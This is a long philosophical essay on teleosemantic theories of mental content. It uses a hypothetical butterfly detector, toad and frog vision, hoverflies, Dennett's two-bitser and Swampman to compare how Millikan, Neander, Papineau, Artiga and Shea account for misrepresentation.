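Millikan's theory of representation begins with two mechanisms, a producer that makes the state and a consumer that uses it to guide behaviour. In the butterfly case, the visual cells are the producer, and the consumer is whatever turns their firing into a lunge. The two evolved to work together, so each is useful only because of the other. They can also belong to different animals. A beaver that smacks the water with its tail produces a signal, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers.

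The content of the firing depends on the function of its consumer. Lunging evolved because it put food in the animal's mouth. Millikan calls the explanation of how it did so on past occasions a "Normal explanation", with a capital N to mark the term as technical. That explanation includes the facts that the animal's muscles worked and that something edible was in front of the animal when the cells fired. The second condition is the one that had to match the firing for the lunge to succeed, so the content of the firing is that food is here.

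This procedure might seem to let in too many conditions. Lunges also needed oxygen and gravity, but the firing surely doesn't mean that there is enough oxygen. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that oxygen was also there when the cells were silent, so it isn't specific to the firing. A harder objection is that a meal also depended on the butterfly having no disease and on no predator standing beside it, so the firing might have to mean "healthy butterfly with no predator nearby". Millikan answers that the cells could have the function of matching such a condition only if some sign of it reached them, and none did. This is plausible, but it makes the content depend on what the producer is sensitive to as well as what the consumer needs, and philosophers disagree about whether the original theory allowed for that.

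However, the procedure easily excludes the pattern on the retina, which purely statistical theories could not do. If the pattern had occurred without the butterfly, the animal would have lunged and caught no food. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* describes a real case to which the same reasoning applies. Red-backed salamanders forage much less when they detect certain odours, which usually come from predators such as garter snakes. An odour sets off the salamander's internal state, but the benefit of foraging less outweighed the lost food only when a predator was nearby, so the state means that a predator is nearby.

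The theory also assigns contents to states that have never occurred. A returning honeybee performs a dance whose direction and length vary with the position of the nectar it has found, and other bees fly to the place the dance indicates. Their past flights succeeded when a single rule linked dances to the position of nectar. A dance for a spot that no bee has ever visited falls under the same rule, so it has a definite content. The butterfly animal's system can represent much less, but its firings still vary in time and place. A firing at noon by the pond means there is food by the pond at noon.

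Learning can also give an animal a new function. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, describes how a rat that falls ill after eating something later refuses anything with that taste. If the rat ate soap, its inherited mechanism now has the function of keeping it away from soap, even if no rat had ever fallen ill after eating soap before. This holds even if an infection caused the illness and the soap was harmless. Similarly, a young animal that tuned a rough detector in its first weeks could acquire its own normal trigger without its species having to evolve. Some philosophers count learning as its own kind of selection, and training a neural network might count as one too.

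### Normal is not usual

A normal trigger may be rare, just as a function may rarely be performed. Millikan points out that a sperm cell's function is to reach an egg, because only sperm that reached eggs passed on the tail that sperm swim with, even though nearly all sperm die on the way.

Hoverflies are a case closer to the butterfly detector. The male of many species hovers in one spot and darts off after passing females. According to the biologists Collett and Land, whose work Millikan draws on, he also darts after pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges, and only very occasionally after a female. He could hardly be more indiscriminate, but his manner of pursuit is precise. He turns through the angle of the target's image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second,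 for example, that gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees to the other side. This rule produces an interception if the target is the size of a female hoverfly, which he first sees from about 0.7 metres away, and if it cruises at a female's usual 8 metres per second. So although most of what he chases is not female, the geometry of the chase fits females. (This also shows that a claim about past selection can have evidence in the present.)

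The rule "dart after everything of about this apparent size" would describe the hoverfly's behaviour better, since he follows it almost without fail. But that isn't what the mechanism is for, because his ancestors left offspring only when they caught females. Millikan adds a case in which the mechanism ignores images that move at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. A rule with an exception for those speeds would then describe every healthy male exactly, but ignoring such images never helped any ancestor to mate. The exception is therefore part of his dispositions and not his function. In the same way, a full list of what does and doesn't set off the butterfly detector would describe its dispositions rather than its function.

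How often a detector can be wrong and still be worth having depends on costs and benefits. Suppose that a butterfly provides 100 units of energy and a lunge costs 1. If *p* is the share of firings at butterflies, the average gain per firing is

100*p* − 1,

which is positive as long as more than one firing in a hundred is at a butterfly. In the meadow, where *p* is 0.97, the animal gains 96 units per firing. In the park, where *p* is 0.05, it still gains 4. If the species had evolved in the park, selection could have kept the detector there too, provided that no better one came along. All of the gain would have come from the 50 butterflies in each 1,000 firings, and none from the paper.

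So the share of firings caused by paper doesn't matter. Past firings helped the animals because there was a butterfly to eat, and the 950 firings at paper in the park are false. Eliasmith's theory left open whether the meadow's or the park's frequencies fix the content for an animal that had moved. Here neither set does, because it was enough that butterflies were sometimes there when the cells fired and that the animals did well as a result.

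What counts as normal is different for a mouse, a shark and a tapeworm, and Millikan (1989) sees no way to say what it is for each without mentioning the conditions in which its ancestors' dispositions helped them. She rejects defining normal conditions as the average ones or the best ones. If someone shot every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, but Amos's legs would still be for running on the ground. The best conditions for a mouse would include a world without cats, in which fleeing from cats would have no point.

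### Starting from desires

David Papineau, a British philosopher, reaches a similar result by starting with desires. In his earlier theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. A belief is then true under the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose someone wants food and goes to the fridge because of a certain belief. Going there will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

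The theory is harder to apply to most human thinking. Someone who goes to the fridge also relies on beliefs about where it is and how to open it, and the trip may fail even if all these beliefs are true. People also have desires with no selective history, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that such a desire combines concepts that got their contents from simpler desires and beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this reply still needs to be worked out.

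The butterfly animal may have no desires, so Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a more general version. If a consumer whose purpose is to achieve some end responds to a state with some behaviour, the state represents the condition that ensures the behaviour will achieve that end. Here the state is firing and the behaviour is lunging, but the end is harder to identify, because lunging catches a butterfly, which fills the stomach, which nourishes the animal, which helps it to have young. Papineau chooses catching the butterfly, because he takes a mechanism's specific function to be the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. If the animal catches a butterfly but can't digest it, the fault is in its stomach, not its lunge.

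On Papineau's version the firing means "butterfly", while on Millikan's theory it means "food". Firings at paper are errors on both. But if some of the butterflies are poisonous, firings at them are presumably correct on Papineau's version and errors on Millikan's.

Critics of both theories object that evolution selects for success, not truth. Papineau considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, believing it has water. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way, so it gets its drink even though its belief was false. Papineau replies that the belief did not do its own job, which was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Similarly, if the butterfly animal lunges at a scrap of paper and happens to catch a beetle on it, the animal gets a meal, but not in the way the detector's firings led to meals in the past.

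Beliefs that help because they are false are harder to explain. Papineau supposes that most people who are not depressed overrate their own social standing, and that this keeps them enterprising. He proposes that such a belief has two functions: keeping up morale and guiding action towards whatever the person wants. In his view, only the second fixes the belief's content, and it still requires the belief to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money, wrongly believing they are popular, won't win it. The reply works, but it requires a reason to treat guiding action as the function that matters for content.

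### The function of being caused by something

Other versions of teleosemantics keep more of the causal theories. After 1981, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On his definition, a state indicates something only if the thing is there, so it can't indicate something falsely. But a state that has the function of indicating something can sometimes fail to indicate it, and then it misrepresents.

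Dretske's example of bacteria with tiny internal magnets shows where this account is incomplete. An experimenter can hold a bar magnet nearby and lead the bacteria up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The internal magnets indicate wrongly if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

The philosopher Karen Neander, who developed this approach further, proposed that a perceptual state represents whatever the system evolved to produce that state in response to. To exclude nearer causes, such as the light at the eye, she added that the system responds to them only as a means of responding to the thing itself. The butterfly animal's cells evolved to respond to a pattern on the retina because doing so was a way of responding to something yellow and fluttering, not the other way around. Unlike Fodor's asymmetry,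 this one may be a fact about the past.

On Neander's theory, however, the firing means that something yellow and fluttering is there, rather than "butterfly", so fluttering paper makes it true. The cells are not sensitive to whether a thing is a butterfly or nutritious, and a system cannot have been selected for a sensitivity it never had. Neander defended this kind of content with research on frog and toad vision.

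The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case that illustrates the disagreement. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy being in. Each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection spreads the mutation for this reason alone. The state means "red" on Neander's theory and "no snorf here" on Millikan's, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would happily walk up to a red flag planted among them.

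Pietroski thinks this refutes Millikan's theory. Papineau replies that what the state means depends on what else it does. If the kimu have general-purpose vision and also use it to find apples or avoid blood, then only "red" fits all those uses. But if the state does nothing except get them away from snorf, it isn't absurd to say that the state is about safety from snorf. The butterfly detector has only one use, so on this reasoning "butterfly" or "food" is a reasonable reading. If the animal also used the same cells to find yellow flowers to sleep in, "yellow" would be a better reading.

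### Error without an interpreter

Whichever version is right, the standard of error doesn't come from an observer. This matters because explanations of meaning easily become circular. A sentence has its meaning because of how speakers understand it, but their understanding consists of further mental states, which need meanings too. Papineau avoids this by treating interpretation as action. The consumer interprets the firing as "butterfly" by lunging, which is appropriate if a butterfly is there and requires no further thought about butterflies.

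Millikan (1990) uses the same idea against a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. A person who has never added 68 and 57 means something by "plus" that makes 125 the right answer. But another rule, "quus", gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If the person has only added numbers below 57, all their sums fit both rules. The person's dispositions don't settle which rule they mean, since people are disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic. An instruction in the person's head doesn't settle it either, because the instruction could also be read in more than one way.

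Millikan concludes that the most basic purposes cannot be ones that anybody represents. The male hoverfly almost certainly carries no formula for his turns, but his ancestors' successes determine which turn he is supposed to make, and he can fail to make it. "Supposed to" has no more moral force here than when a doctor says what a pineal gland is supposed to secrete. Human rule-following is far more complicated, so Millikan's claim that it rests on learned purposes of the same biological kind is more speculative. The butterfly case does not depend on that claim. What fed the animal's ancestors is enough to determine what the firing means, whatever a biologist finds it useful to say, so a biologist can investigate the meaning and get it wrong.

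## Is a working detector wrong when a yellow leaf sets it off?

The butterfly detector is working normally when a leaf sets it off. Its cells respond to yellow flutter, as they did in the animal's ancestors, and the animal lunges. If the firing is still an error, then a part can do everything it evolved to do and produce a false state. Philosophers who base content on selected function disagree about whether the firing is an error. They argue mostly about frogs and toads, because biologists know in some detail what makes those animals snap.

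### What frogs and toads snap at

Frogs hunt on land by sight. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain. They looked for the stimulus that made each fibre most active, and then for the aspect of that stimulus that the activity depended on, so that changing anything else made little difference. The activity depended mostly on how brightness varied from place to place within a patch of the scene, rather than on how bright the light was.

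Some fibres responded best when a dark object, smaller than the patch the fibre covers, entered the patch, stopped, and then moved intermittently. Changing the lighting or moving a picture of grass and flowers behind the object did not affect the response. The picture alone produced no response. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". But a frog will leap at a small moving thing whether or not it is an insect, and it ignores insects that lie still, so "perceivers of small dark moving things" would describe the recordings just as well.

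In the 1960s, the German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began counting how often common toads responded to dummies. He moved one dummy, a small bar, past the toad either lengthwise, like a crawling worm, or broadside. Toads readily hunted the bar when it moved lengthwise and mostly ignored it when it moved broadside. The bar's size and colour were the same in both cases, so the toads must have responded to how its shape was related to its motion.

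The cells that track this difference are in the toad's midbrain, in a circuit that Ewert found and Collier (2018) describes in *Seeing Past Causes*. Signals from the retina reach two groups of cells, T5.1 in the optic tectum (the main visual area of the midbrain) and TH3 in a region just in front of it. T5.1 cells excite a third group, T5.2, and TH3 cells inhibit it. As a result, T5.2 cells fire most at a rectangle moving lengthwise, or at a moving square whose sides are no longer than 43 per cent of the width of the toad's snout (8.6 millimetres for a 20-millimetre snout).

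There is good evidence that the T5.2 cells guide the hunt. *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* reports that these cells fired before and while a toad turned towards its prey, then went silent during the snap. Their peak firing rate also depended on the toad's motivation and attention. After damage to the region in front of the tectum, where the inhibiting cells are, both the T5.2 cells and the hunting toad stopped preferring worm-like shapes.

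Toads also come across dummies in nature. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes bad to them and, Collier notes, doesn't count as toad prey. But it sets off their T5.2 cells, as a yellow leaf sets off the butterfly detector, and they hunt it.

### Two arguments about a cardboard worm

Suppose a toad snaps at a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm. Millikan's theory, on which content depends on what a state's consumer needs, implies that the toad has made a mistake:

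1. A state's content is the condition that had to hold, on past occasions, for its consumer to do its job in the normal way.
2. The consumer of the T5.2 firing is the machinery for catching prey, and its job is to get food into the toad.
3. It did that job only when there was food in front of the toad.
4. So the firing means that food is there, and it is false if only cardboard is there.

Vervet monkeys make the first premise more plausible. As Papineau describes, the monkeys run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean "leopard", "eagle" and "snake" because those are the dangers the responses suit.

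Neander reached the opposite conclusion in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), which devotes a chapter to toads. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, summarise her theory, and for the toad it gives this argument:

1. A simple sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state.
2. A system can have the function of responding to a property only if the property makes a difference to its response.
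3. Being worm-shaped and moving lengthwise makes a difference to T5.2 cells. Being food does not, since the cells also fire at red earthworms and cardboard.
4. So the firing means that a worm-like moving thing is there, and it is true if the thing is cardboard.

Few people dispute the facts about toads in these arguments. They disagree about the first premise of each, which concerns whether a state's content comes from what the animal uses the state for or from what its senses evolved to respond to. The table applies both theories to the butterfly detector.

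| What happens | Do the cells work properly? | Millikan: "food is there" | Neander: "a yellow fluttering thing is there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible yellow butterfly sets them off | Yes | True | True |
| A poisonous yellow butterfly sets them off | Yes | False | True |
| A fluttering leaf or scrap of paper sets them off | Yes | False | True |
| An electrode sets them off, with nothing in view | Yes | False | False |
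| Damaged cells fire at a grey stone | No | False | False |
| Damaged cells fire at random just as an edible butterfly flies past | No | True | True |

Error and malfunction can therefore occur separately. In the last row, the cells are defective but the firing happens to be true. On Millikan's theory, the firing in the third row is false even though nothing is wrong with the cells. Millikan can say that they failed to do what they are for, which is to fire when there is food, but that they failed because of what was in front of them, much as a healthy sperm fails if it never meets an egg. Neander's theory also allows errors without malfunction, but in a detector this simple an ordinary leaf can't cause one. It takes something like an electrode or a flickering light shone into the eye.

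When one of the toads with brain damage hunts a strip of cardboard moving broadside, the firing is false on both theories, because there is no food and no worm-like motion.

Neander thinks that an account of content should fit the best scientific explanation of what the animal can do. Biologists explain how the toad's brain picks out a shape moving in a certain direction, and no stage of that process picks out anything about nutrition. *How Frogs See the World* similarly proposes to test theories of content against the best explanations of animal behaviour, and argues that Millikan's theory fails for the frog. It argues that the content should include being small, dark and moving, which her theory leaves out, but not being frog food.

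Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that this kind of test is neutral. One of Neander's principles is that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents. They object that this principle is already a vague version of a causal theory, so someone who rejects causal theories has no reason to accept it.

Collier objects that biologists also want to explain why the toad snaps. A person who looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella does so because they think it will rain, and the needle's position alone doesn't explain why taking an umbrella makes sense. Similarly, snapping makes sense if there is prey, but not simply because something long is moving lengthwise. Ewert himself writes about prey detection as well as shapes. Collier therefore proposes that a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, and that the toad's firing has two contents. It evolved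 to vary with the presence of prey, and it does so by varying with the presence of worm-like things.

On this view, the butterfly animal in the park is wrong about food 950 times and right about yellow flutter every time. That may be a complete answer. Collier's argument against Neander is weaker than it looks, because Neander can also explain why snapping makes sense. Toads snap at worm-like things because such things were often food for their ancestors. This explanation includes the history of the firing, but it doesn't require the firing to mean "prey".

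Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, denies that such simple states represent anything. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023) explains that, for Burge, real perception requires constancy, the ability to track the same feature of the world as the stimulation of the senses changes. We see a ball as staying the same size as it rolls away, although its image on the retina shrinks. Bacteria that steer by tiny magnets lack this ability. Their sensitivity to the magnetic field, together with the biological function of that sensitivity, explains everything they do, and calling their states accurate or inaccurate adds nothing. If the butterfly detector is like this, its firing at a leaf is useless but not inaccurate.

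De Sá Pereira accepts this argument for bacteria but not for a tiger stalking a deer. The tiger keeps track of the deer's size and position as both animals move. The butterfly detector is somewhere in between. It recognises yellow flutter at various distances and angles, but it can't do much else.

Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, argues that even simple detectors have content. Crickets have a nerve cell called AN2 that responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats and makes the cricket steer away. Artiga applies Dretske's distinction between a triggering cause and a structuring cause here. The ultrasound is the triggering cause, since it explains why the cell fires now. The bats are part of the structuring cause, since they explain why the cell is connected to steering away and not to some other movement. In the same way, a scrap of paper explains why the butterfly animal lunges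 at a given moment, but the butterflies its ancestors ate explain why the firing leads to a lunge at all. Burge could accept these facts and still ask why we should call the structuring cause a content. His objection is therefore partly about how demanding our concept of representation should be.

### Butterfly, food and yellow flutter

Millikan and Neander can disagree about the leaf because butterflies, food and yellow flutter were all present whenever an ancestor gained from a lunge. Fodor concluded that evolution can't determine which one a state means in such cases. He wrote, in a passage that Collier quotes, that Darwin cares how many flies a frog eats, but "not what description you eat them under".

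The distinction between selection for and selection of answers part of this objection. Collier points out that even if all the worm-like things in the toad's past had been brown, there would have been no selection for firing at brown things, because the colour made no difference. But food and worm-like motion both made a difference, since the cells would have been useless if the things they responded to hadn't been food, and they wouldn't have fired without the motion.

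Fodor sometimes used a different example, a frog whose state might mean "fly or pellet". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, sets this example aside because pellets played no part in the frog's evolution. One could just as well ask why the state doesn't mean "fly or flying pig". Such made-up combinations are a problem for every theory that distinguishes natural properties from artificial ones, not just theories of content.

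In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan accepts that what evolution has selected for is often indeterminate. But she thinks the indeterminacy is local, so most of nature's purposes are definite within fairly narrow limits. That is plausible for the butterfly detector, whose firing clearly doesn't mean "bird" or "rain". But it is still unsettled whether the firing means "butterfly" or "yellow fluttering thing".

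Artiga tries to settle the choice by looking at how the properties are related. He builds on a proposal by the philosopher Manolo Martínez, who noticed that a detector can evolve only if the properties that make it useful keep occurring together, which requires something to hold them together. In a mosquito, for example, biological mechanisms ensure that the same small body has wings and nutrients. Martínez identifies the content with the smallest cluster of properties that includes all the candidates and that such mechanisms hold together. Artiga objects that the proposal doesn't exclude patterns of light on the retina, which also accompanied the mosquitoes. The proposal also has trouble with a state that simply means "red", since being red may not involve any such cluster.

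Artiga's own answer has two steps. First, he uses Millikan's method to find the set *P* of properties that explain how the consumer succeeded in the past. Then he takes the content to be the part of *P* that best explains why the properties in *P* tend to occur together. For the butterfly animal, let

*P* = {butterfly, small enough to swallow, slow in flight, nutritious}.

There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pick one property and ask whether it explains another. Being a butterfly explains the other three, because the way a butterfly grows gives it a small body, slow flight and nutrients. Being nutritious doesn't explain why a thing flies slowly, and being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. So "butterfly" explains three other properties and the rest explain none, and the firing means "butterfly". A leaf or scrap of paper makes it false. (Yellow isn't in *P*, because it helped only by setting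 off the detector. Once the animal had lunged, a white butterfly would have fed it just as well.)

The state's content is less specific if the ancestors ate several species. Real dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains why a thing is small and nutritious just as well as being a mosquito does, so Artiga accepts that the dragonfly's state means something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and so on. He thinks "bug" is a fair approximation. By the same rule, the state of a toad that eats worms and millipedes as well as flies should mean a long list of prey, although Artiga says that a toad snapping at cardboard falsely represents a fly. The toad is wrong about the cardboard either way, since cardboard isn't on the list.

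Artiga argues that content depends on the property that explains the others because that property makes the best sense of the animal's behaviour. When their nest is too hot, honeybees collect a clear liquid and use its evaporation to cool the nest. Saying that they represent water explains why the thing they collect is liquid, evaporates and cools. This is a good reason for a biologist to describe the bees that way. It is less clearly a reason to think their brain states are about water and not about its cooling effect, because the bees don't need to know what makes water cool things.

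### How far out the content lies

Even if we could choose between the butterfly's properties, the firing might still be about something nearer to the detector in the causal chain, such as the pattern on the retina. This is the distality problem again. Artiga calls it the horizontal problem, and uses "the vertical problem" for the choice between properties of the same thing.

Millikan's theory excludes the retinal pattern as the content, because the pattern without the butterfly would not have fed the animal. Artiga adds that we must take the firing as given when we ask what made the lunge succeed, because otherwise everything that led to the firing would be part of the answer. Neander needs a separate rule, the Distality Principle. If her theory would otherwise assign several contents to a state, only the one furthest back in the causal chain counts. The T5.2 firing therefore represents a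 worm-like thing in the world rather than its image in the toad's eye.

However, Millikan's method can also give a state a meaning that isn't in the causal chain. On her theory, the state that draws Pietroski's kimu up the hill to the red sunrise means "no snorf here", although the absence of snorfs, the kimu's predators, doesn't cause the state. Artiga's second step doesn't help, because the redness of the sunrise only got the kimu to go up the hill and isn't one of the properties that explain why it survived there.

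One could require that a state's content be something that both causes the state and is needed by the consumer. That would exclude both "no snorf here" and "red", leaving the kimu's state with no content. A butterfly seems to meet both conditions, since it sets off the detector and feeds the animal. But Neander would say that it sets off the detector because it is yellow and fluttering, not because it is a butterfly or food. Whether "butterfly" passes therefore depends on whether the cause has to be the thing itself or the particular property that made the difference. In both cases, the property that sets off the state differs from the one that makes it useful. The kimu are the more extreme case because the butterfly at least has both properties, while for the kimu they belong to different things.

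### Always wrong in the same way

On all these versions of teleosemantics, something in the past determines what a state means, so the state must sometimes have been true. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that this rules out a kind of error that may really exist, in which a state is wrong about the same things in the same way every time. She compares this to an examination that is reliable but not valid, which gives each student much the same mark every time but doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

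Her main example is colour. Suppose that nothing in the world has the colours we see, and that tomatoes only have a surface that reflects light in a certain way. Our experience of a tomato as red is then always false, but it still helps us find a red car in a car park or tell ripe fruit from unripe. If it was useful to our ancestors too, teleosemantics implies that the experience represents whatever it usefully tracked, which is the way the surface reflects light, and so the experience is true. Mendelovici objects to a theory of content that decides in advance whether colours are an illusion, though she doesn't claim that they are.

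Artiga, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that teleosemantics allows for a lot of repeated error. Fine hairs on a cockroach's rear respond to fast-moving air and make it run. Most of these alarms are probably false, but they mean "predator" because running saved the ancestors that were in danger. A toad raised in a laboratory on nothing but moving pellets may be wrong about flies all its life, and if flies died out, every toad would be wrong about them.

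These examples led Mendelovici to tighten her definition in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016). There, a state reliably misrepresents a property if it represents that property, is false whenever the animal applies it to something, and reliably occurs in the same kind of situation. The cockroach no longer qualifies, since some of its alarms are true. The laboratory toads still do, but the pellets feed them, so if selection continues in the laboratory, the state will come to mean "pellet" in their descendants and will then be true. Teleosemantics can't allow what Mendelovici calls a clean case, which is a state that is always false but useful, and that stays the same for many generations.

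The butterfly animal in the park shows how narrow that category is. If its descendants stay there, they can go on being wrong 19 times out of 20 for as long as the species lasts, because they still get food from the butterflies and none from the paper. But this isn't a clear example, since one firing in 20 is true. If the butterflies die out, every firing is false, but then the detector is useless and selection will no longer preserve it. If the paper is sticky with sugar and the animals live on that, the firing will eventually come to mean something that is true of the sugary paper.

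Artiga agrees that teleosemantics excludes clean cases, but he doesn't think this is an objection. If a state represents whatever explains its selection, then obviously it can't represent something else instead. Mendelovici answers that an unwelcome consequence is still unwelcome when it is obvious. She imagines someone who holds the "I'm Psychic Theory", on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. The theory implies that whatever this person imagines is true, and pointing out that implication would not defend the theory.

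She gives two reasons for thinking that clean cases are possible. First, they could explain some of our mistakes. We tell things apart by how heavy they feel, but we also tend to infer that a thing that is hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon. Perhaps we perceive heaviness as a property of the thing alone, when we actually track a relation between the thing and the planet. Psychologists should be able to investigate this. Second, teleosemantics makes it too easy to prove that things exist. If colour experiences are useful in the normal way, we could conclude that there are colours, or once were, by investigating only ourselves.

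Artiga replies to the second point that scientists often reason this way. Some researchers think that mammals evolved a fear of spiders. Critics object that only 0.1 per cent of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, so the fear would hardly have been an advantage. Both sides assume that if such a fear evolved, there must have been enough dangerous spiders in the past. The reply is fair for spiders, where we have independent evidence of what the fear is a response to, but part of the dispute about colour is whether our experience is about a way of reflecting light.

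Mendelovici's objection is strongest for human experience, because people can say something about what they experience without a theory of content. Mendelovici and Bourget point out that people can tell by introspection that they are thinking of a white beach and not the inside of a volcano. They add that colours don't seem to us like ways of reflecting light. We have no such evidence for a butterfly detector. If yellow butterflies had never existed and the animal's ancestors had always lived on yellow moths, nothing about the animal would suggest that its detector was wrongly indicating butterflies when it fired.

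## When history and present behaviour disagree, which fixes the meaning?

In the meadow, yellow butterflies fed the animal's ancestors and they feed the animal now, so its history and its present life suggest the same meaning for the firing. In the park, they can suggest different meanings. Suppose the butterflies there die out, but a sweet factory opens nearby, and the yellow scraps that blow about are now sugary wrappers. The animal gets 10 units of energy from each wrapper and a lunge still uses 1, so it gains 9 units per firing, more than the average of 4 it gained when one firing in 20 was at a butterfly. The animal and its descendants can live on wrappers, using the same cells.

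If the detector's firing always meant "food is there", its meaning doesn't have to change when it fires at a sugary wrapper, because the wrapper is food. If the firing meant "butterfly", the first firing at a wrapper is false, but it is less clear whether the ten-thousandth is false too.

### A coin checker in Panama

A vending machine raises the same question. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a "two-bitser" (two bits is slang for a quarter), the part of an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters and rejects other things. When it accepts a coin, it goes into a state he calls Q, but some metal slugs also put it into Q. The owners tolerate a few slugs because a more accurate checker would cost more than it saved, much as a few lunges at leaves persisted under natural selection.

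Suppose someone ships the two-bitser to Panama without changing anything inside it. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as U.S. quarters, so an ordinary vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. In its first week there, the two-bitser takes in 990 quarter-balboas and 10 U.S. quarters. It has made 990 mistakes if Q still means "U.S. quarter", but 10 if Q now means "quarter-balboa".

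For Dennett, the answer depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, then accepting them is its function from the start, and even its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones mean "quarter-balboa" once someone notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

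The butterfly detector is more like the two-bitser that arrived by mistake, since nobody chose it for the park. But it also has no owner to notice that it is useful there, so if anything gives it a new job, it must be the wrappers' effect on the animals.

### A man without a past

Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) opens with a passage the American philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987, in which he imagines a creature that functions normally but has no history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. But Davidson denies that it can recognise his friends, since "it never cognized anything in the first place",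 and he doesn't see how it can have any thoughts.

Many other philosophers find it obvious that Swampman would have thoughts, and use him as an objection to teleosemantics. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp*, describes Swampman considering a change of career and wondering how he got from a seminar room into a swamp. If he really wonders, then a state can represent something without any history of selection.

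Lightning could also make a perfect copy of the butterfly animal in the meadow. The copy's cells would fire at the first butterfly that flew past, and the copy would lunge and eat it.

### History decides

Millikan and Papineau both accept that, on their theories, Swampman's states at first represent nothing, because selected functions come from past selection and he has no past. Millikan defends this using what she calls real kinds, groups that support many reliable inferences "not accidentally but for good reason". What doctors learn from some humans applies to others because humans have common ancestors. Swampman resembles humans only by accident, so he isn't one of them, and facts about human thought don't support any conclusions about him.

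Some facts about humans do extend to Swampman, which is a problem for this defence. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human would, because falling doesn't depend on ancestry. Millikan therefore needs a reason to think that having thoughts does depend on it. Showing that our predictions about Swampman lack support isn't enough, because both sides agree that they would come true.

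Papineau compares the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. Demski's online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* explains that we can imagine a different chemical that behaves just like water, but this doesn't show that water isn't H₂O. Similarly, a theory of representation has to fit the creatures that exist. Papineau concedes that present properties alone could explain behaviour, including Swampman's, but he sees no benefit in such explanations while there are no swamp creatures. Shea answers that if both kinds of explanation worked equally well for real animals, the absence of swamp creatures would be no reason to prefer the historical kind.

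Real creatures could also lack the right history. Sebastián (2017), in *Functions and mental representation*, describes how genetic engineering could produce human-like individuals who are not, in the relevant sense, products of natural selection. A much more ordinary example is the first animal born with the butterfly cells. They came from a new mutation, so no past success explained why she had them. A strict historical theory implies that only her offspring's firings meant anything, even though she caught butterflies just as they later did.

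Richmond notes that philosophers have used real organisms with new traits to make this point, and that defenders of history can always dispute the details. They can say, for example, that the cells might have inherited a function from an older visual system that already guided the animals to food. They can also accept the result, because any history has to start somewhere. I doubt anyone would object much to that for a few cells, but Swampman is harder to dismiss because he would tell us what he was thinking.

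To determine what the firing means in the park animals, a historical theory has to specify how much history counts. If only recent selection counts, the firing gets a new meaning once responding to wrappers has helped animals with the cells outbreed those without them. That takes at least a generation, so the animals that moved from the meadow are wrong about wrappers for the rest of their lives, even if they eat well.

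### Recent feedback decides

Shea lets a state's meaning change faster. He sets aside conscious states, beliefs and desires, and asks about simpler ones, such as those that guide a reaching hand. Their content depends on the system's "task functions". An outcome is a task function if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces it robustly, from a range of starting points and in spite of disturbances.
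2. Either someone designed the system to produce it, or producing it has systematically helped systems of this kind to reproduce, helped this one to learn to produce it, or kept this organism alive.

A state then represents the condition it has to match for the system to achieve such an outcome in its usual way. Shea's main addition to standard teleosemantics is the last part of the second condition, which allows an organism's own survival to give its behaviour a function.

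He illustrates the idea with a small machine that comes together by chance when an earthquake hits an engineer's workshop. It moves up and down a workbench and always stops at the same point, until a random event inside it makes it stop somewhere else. So far, nothing determines whether this is an error or a success at a new task. But suppose there was a power source at the old stopping point, and the machine had already recharged there several times. Those recharges help to explain why it is still running, so stopping elsewhere is a failure.

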